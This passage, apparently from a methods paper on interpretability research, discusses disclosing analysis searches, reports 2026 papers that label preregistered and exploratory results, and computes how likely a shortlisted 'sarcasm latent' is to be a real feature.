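- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain open

The paper does not require every author to use its formal notation. Much of the work takes few resources, and researchers can estimate some of the uncertainty by resampling activations they have already recorded.

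The procedure does not specifically include the number of candidates searched or the assumed base rate, and a reader needs both to calculate a probability. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend disclosing the analyses tried and the rule for choosing among them. They treat any count as a minimum, because nobody can list every analysis a researcher might have tried. They also warn that researchers who disclose a long search may do worse in peer review than those who don't, so editors would have to stop treating disclosure as a weakness.

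Some recent papers report this way. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which tests whether language models hold intermediate values while solving arithmetic problems, labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot or added afterwards. It marks one preregistered result "unclear" because the gain was 6.4 percentage points, below the pass mark of 8.25. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines structural shortcuts in the data used to score automated explanations, lists its departures from the plan, including a first version of a dataset that the researchers discarded before scoring. Eftekharizadeh reports that a fourth model passed one of the tests, but also gives two other explanations for the pass. For the failed tests, the conclusion is only that the models' use of the cue is "not established".

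The researcher could report that the sarcasm latent was one of 100 shortlisted from 10,000, and that it passed three tests with pass marks fixed in advance. The combined likelihood ratio is about 36, after allowing for artefacts that pass more than one test. If between 1% and 10% of the shortlisted latents are real, the probability that this one is real is between 27% and 80%. For that probability to reach 95%, about 35% of the shortlisted latents would have to be real. The latent is worth further study, but the evidence is too weak to justify using the latent to dismiss threats.
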